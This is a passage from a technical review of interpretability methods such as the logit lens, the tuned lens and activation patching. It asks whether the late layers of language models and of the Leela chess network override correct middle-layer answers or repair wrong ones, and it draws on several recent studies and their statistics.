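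Real networks seem to change how they represent information gradually from layer to layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compared which coordinates vary together at different layers. These patterns matched less the further apart two layers were, though they often changed sharply at the last layer. They also point out that a network may rely on the average of its later layers' updates as a constant, and the logit lens leaves this average out.

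In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often just returned the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically gave some tokens too much probability and others too little. At most layers, its average token probabilities differed from those in the final output by 4 to 5 bits. With a difference of 4 bits, the lens gives the tokens the model favours about a sixteenth of their usual probability, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

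Belrose and colleagues note that the lens suits networks that normalise the stream before each sublayer, whereas Leela normalises it afterwards. The lens still gives sensible readings at Leela's layer 13, where the resulting policy solves about three quarters of the puzzles that the full network solves. That would be nearly impossible if the lens were scrambling the moves.

### A lens trained to match the output

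To correct for differences in format, Belrose and colleagues developed the *tuned lens*, which adjusts a layer's activations before applying the output stage:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ · h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer, and the vector b_ℓ stands in for the average contribution of the layers in between. The researchers leave the network unchanged and train A_ℓ and b_ℓ on ordinary text. Training brings the lens's probabilities q as close as possible to the final output's probabilities p by minimising

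loss = Σ p(i) · ln(p(i)/q(i))

In the two-number example, training would set A to the quarter turn and b to zero, and the lens would correctly show Paris at the middle layer.

The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Belrose and colleagues also found that removing the directions that most affected the tuned lens's readings tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's own output. Oskin (2026) reports in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* that, in a transformer designed to be easier to interpret, a tuned lens reveals the computation behind an answer several layers earlier than the logit lens does.

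The tuned lens's training target, however, makes it harder to detect overrides. The lens learns to predict the network's final answer, which may differ from the one the middle layer favours. If the late layer in the made-up network lowers the correct answer's logit and raises the default's on every training example, b can learn the same two changes, and the lens will show the default winning before the late layer has acted. A tuned lens therefore hides an override most easily when the prior pushes the same way on every input.

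Deng (2026) encountered this problem in *Wrong Before Right* while studying the reverse of an override, in which middle layers lean toward the wrong answer and later layers correct it. A tuned lens trained on the same kind of text as the test prompts made the wrong lean look smaller, but one trained on general text restored it. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned the pattern it was meant to measure. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites other researchers' argument that when a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip it and show the final answer.

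The tuned lens can still reveal some disagreements despite being trained on general text. Belrose and colleagues used it to extend Halawi and colleagues' results on false examples to more models. They also used it to detect prompt injection, often with near-perfect accuracy. But the choice of lens can change the conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, the early preference for common words appears with the tuned lens but not with the logit lens. The paper attributes the logit-lens result to unreliable readings, which usually land on less common tokens because there are many more of them.

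### Checks on a reading

Matched prompts remove some of the lens's errors. Deng wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one element, such as a negation, so that the right answer switches. If m is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other, the quantity of interest at layer ℓ is the difference between the two prompts, a and b:

D(ℓ) = m_a(ℓ) − m_b(ℓ)

The subtraction cancels any constant bias toward either answer. In the hypothetical case where the lens favoured "dog" on every item, only the effect of the descriptions would remain.

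Matching does not correct for a change of coordinates. In the two-number example, a matched prompt whose answer is Rome might give (−1, −2) at the middle layer and therefore (−2, 1) in the final output:

lens at the middle layer: D = (1 − 2) − (−1 + 2) = −2

final output: D = (2 + 1) − (−2 − 1) = 6

The lens shows a lean toward the wrong answers, although the middle layer supported the right ones in both prompts.

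Reversing or shuffling the answers can show whether a model is responding to their content. In *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, Li, Qiu and Xu (2026) gave multiple-choice science questions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text. They added "Let me think step by step." but took the answer from the next token, before the model could write any reasoning. Accuracy fell from 80.8% to 45.5%. When they shuffled the contents of the options, the model still chose whichever option came first 93.5% of the time.

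A probe on the same activations reached 78.9%, and letting the model write its reasoning first gave 75.2%, so the answer was still available to the model. The model was about to begin a sentence, and on questions with images the option letters had a combined probability of about 1.5 in a billion. A researcher who compared only those letters could wrongly conclude that the answer had been suppressed. The effect varied between datasets, and the added sentence raised accuracy on one of them. Li and colleagues note that their shuffling cannot separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position.

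Testing one layer at a time can miss an effect that several layers share. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, intervened on a chosen direction in late layers. At a single layer of Llama-3.3-70B, this changed 32 of 204 answers, while a random direction, used as a control, changed no answers in any model. In Qwen-2.5-72B, intervening on any single layer changed at most one answer, but intervening on several together changed 24 of 74.

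Patching does not depend on the logit lens. Deng copied activations from a middle layer into a neutral prompt and checked which answer the model then favoured. This confirmed a lean toward wrong answers in the larger Qwen2.5 models. For Llama, however, the lean was 0.72 by the logit lens but only 0.023 by patching. Patching could miss part of the lean, because the neutral prompt may not give the later layers the context they normally use. Even so, a gap this large makes comparisons between model families by logit lens alone unreliable.

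### Wrong in the middle, right at the end

Deng's study covered 17 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It used 278 matched pairs that tested negation, permission and similar reversals, and another 200 about who did what to whom. In the 278 pairs, the models' final answers were at least 97% correct, but D often had the wrong sign in the middle layers. For each pair, Deng recorded the *wrong-dip*, the furthest D moved between 25% and 90% of the network's depth in the direction opposite to the final answer.

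Taking the largest excursion over many layers will also pick up noise, so the existence of dips is weak evidence on its own. A stronger test was to weaken the late layers by multiplying each update in the last 15% of the network by a factor α between 0 and 1:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + α · update(ℓ)

If these layers correct errors, weakening them should mostly change the answers to items with large dips, and it did:

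| Model and task | Answers that changed, third of items with the largest dips | Answers that changed, third with the smallest dips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, who did what to whom | 29.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, negation | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0% |

The late layers therefore repair some answers, but most do not depend on them. Setting α to 0 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on negation only from 98% to 95%. Most answers with large dips also survived, probably because the correction had already happened. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the last layer whose prediction differed from the output came, on average, at 55–59% of the network's depth. So "late" in this study often means soon after the middle, whereas Leela loses many of its solutions in the last layer.

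Permanent damage to the late layers had a similar effect. When Deng compressed these layers in small Qwen2.5 models, items with large dips were three to seven times as likely to change as those with small dips. Storing all the weights at lower precision affects every depth, and the dips did not predict which answers this would change.

Some of the results did not reach statistical significance. Deng wrote 96 pairs of questions in everyday language and let the models answer freely. Removing the late updates changed 50% of the answers with large dips and 36% of those with small ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.24). When Deng scored the full text of each answer option instead, the figures for Qwen2.5-7B became 48% and 0% (p = 0.0002). The new scoring was probably a better measure of what the models knew, since it raised Llama's accuracy on intact runs from 54% to 85%.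 But Deng introduced it after the original test had failed, so the result needs replication on new questions. In another set of everyday examples, the effect of compressing the late layers was clear for Qwen2.5-7B (p = 0.0017) but narrowly missed significance for Llama (p = 0.054).

Instruction training made the dips larger in Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters but slightly smaller in Llama-3-8B. The dips also seemed smaller in Qwen3-8B, but this difference was not significant.

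Training can reduce the wrong lean. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with a penalty on wrong leans in the middle layers. This cut the dip, as measured by patching, by 70%. Fine-tuning on the right answers alone made the dip larger, although both fine-tuned models answered nearly every test item correctly.

### Sums that appear only near the end

The right answer may also be missing from the middle layers because the network has not worked it out yet. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) applied the logit lens to the 44-layer model GPT-NeoX-20B on prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". They used 500 additions with numbers up to 99 and 500 with larger numbers. No number exceeded 520, because the model has a single token for each number up to 520.

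Numbers became more probable from around layer 9, but at first they were mostly unrelated to the right sum. For small sums, the right answer emerged around layer 26 and ranked first from about layers 32–34. For larger sums, it emerged around layers 35–40. Its probability then rose sharply in layer 44, the first layer where the top token was a number. If a network like this gives a wrong answer to a large sum, the lens shows no earlier answer that the last layer could have overridden.

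Adding a third number, as in "75 + 16 − 48", lowered accuracy to 12% or less. In 62% of these problems, at most one of the three numbers ever ranked first when the researchers applied the lens to the output of the attention sublayers. They suggest that the model often failed because attention had not brought enough of the problem to the position where the model answers. If so, the error comes from missing inputs rather than a late preference for a default number.

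The lens may still make the computation look later than it is. The plus sign first appeared consistently at layer 37. But when Baeumel and colleagues replaced the attention output at layer 14 with the one from a subtraction problem, the probability of the right sum fell by more than 30%. So information about the operator must have reached the answer position more than 20 layers before it showed up in the lens. Lincroft and colleagues note that information later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

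The right sum could be present earlier in another format. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues' probe could read the answers to arithmetic problems from layer 16 of 32 onward. The GPT-NeoX-20B results therefore don't establish when the sum becomes available, only that the lens gives no sign of a right answer ranking ahead in earlier layers and then being overtaken.

### Errors that form early

Some wrong answers appear early and pass through the late layers unchanged. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-Omni, which answers questions about sound recordings. They gave the model each clip once as sound and once as a caption it had written itself. For a recording of a roar, it answered "lion" from the sound and "wolf" from the caption.

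The researchers collected 73 clips that the model answered correctly from the sound and wrongly from the caption, and used the logit lens to find where the wrong answer first took the lead in the caption run. The median point was 12% of the way through the network. In 62 of the 73 cases (84.9%), the wrong answer had formed before the output layer.

However, these clips could hardly have produced many overrides. The captions left out the detail that decided the answer, so the model usually had no right answer for its late layers to displace. The study shows what errors from missing information look like, but not how common they are compared with overrides.

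The early timing is also uncertain. Fan and colleagues limit their main claims to the middle layers because early readings are noisy, yet 46 of the 73 wrong answers first took the lead in the early layers. In a control on the sound runs, with the questions and options unchanged, the early-layer lens readings were right 41.0% of the time with the real recording and 38.0% with silence, so they depended very little on the recording. In the middle layers, the figures were 40.0% and 21.8%, where guessing would give 25%.

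Patching gives firmer evidence about the timing of right answers. The researchers silenced ten clips that the model had answered correctly, then copied the activations at the audio positions back in from the normal runs. This restored the right answer for all ten clips when done in the early layers, for nine in the middle layers, and for none in the last fifth of the network. By that depth, the necessary information from the audio must already have reached the answer position.

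### Counting changes in both directions

To show that late layers tend to override right answers, researchers need to count how often they turn a right answer wrong and how often they turn a wrong one right, on the same inputs. Accuracy gives only the difference between these counts:

right at the end − right in the middle = (wrong → right) − (right → wrong)

If accuracy on 100 questions falls by 10 points, the late layers may have made 10 right answers wrong and corrected none, or made 40 wrong and corrected 30. A sudden late change is also not a sign of error by itself. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) reports that in models that take images and text, such changes occur with both right and wrong answers, and only their direction is related to correctness.

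The researchers also have to choose the middle layer beforehand. If four options were equally likely to lead at each of eight layers, and the layers were independent, the right one would lead at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90%

Neighbouring layers in a real network are far from independent, and a chess position usually has many more than four legal moves, so luck plays a smaller part in Leela. But any definition that accepts a lead at any layer, as the definition of a forgotten puzzle does, will include some puzzles where the lead was luck.

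Luo and Yu (2026) report both counts directly in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*. Their model, Huginn-3.5B, is a language model that applies the same block of layers repeatedly, for up to 32 steps in this experiment. The number of steps is adjustable, so an answer after four steps is closer to normal use than a logit-lens reading of an ordinary network. The table compares the answers at an earlier step with those at step 32 for 128 questions from MMLU and 128 from ARC, a set of science questions.

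| Questions | Earlier step | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Wrong → different wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 24 | 7 | 30 |
| MMLU | 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| ARC | 4 | 23 | 27 | 51 |
| ARC | 8 | 21 | 12 | 44 |
| ARC | 16 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

After step 4, seven MMLU answers went from right to wrong, while more than three times as many went from wrong to right. From step 16 onward, the two counts are nearly equal. A researcher who looked only at the seven answers that became wrong could present each as an override.

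Many of these changes may be random, especially on ARC, where the final answers were right on only 27 of 128 questions, fewer than the 32 expected from guessing. To estimate the role of chance, Luo and Yu reassigned the changes in the four options' scores among the options in every possible order. Averaged over steps 8, 16 and 24, repairs on MMLU were 2.0 percentage points more common than with the shuffled changes, and spoiled answers were 0.4 points more common. On ARC, both were about 1.7 points more common. The later steps therefore show a slight tendency to improve answers on MMLU and no clear tendency either way on ARC.

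For Leela, Sandmann and colleagues report both kinds of change, but on separate sets of puzzles. After layer 13, the right move ranks first in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles and does not yet rank first in 23.3% of solved ones. Solved puzzles are much more common, however. Leela solved 8,860 of the 10,000 general puzzles without steering, and the steering results imply that about 450 of the rest were forgotten. If the same rates applied to the general puzzles, the last layer would have changed roughly

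right → wrong: 0.437 × 450 ≈ 200

wrong → right: 0.233 × 8,860 ≈ 2,060

On this estimate, Leela's last layer corrects a wrong move in about ten puzzles for every one where it replaces a correct move with a wrong one. The estimate is rough because the researchers had filtered both sets of puzzles, but the rates would have to be very different to reverse the result.

The language-model studies mostly don't show how often late layers repair a wrong answer and how often they override a right one. Halawi and colleagues report accuracy with and without the late layers, which shows only the net effect. Venkatesh found a sublayer that changes counts in both directions, but tested too few lists to estimate how often each happens. Fan and colleagues traced 73 caption runs that all ended in a wrong answer, so none could contain a repair. In Deng's main set, at least 97% of final answers were right,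 so very few cases could contain an override.
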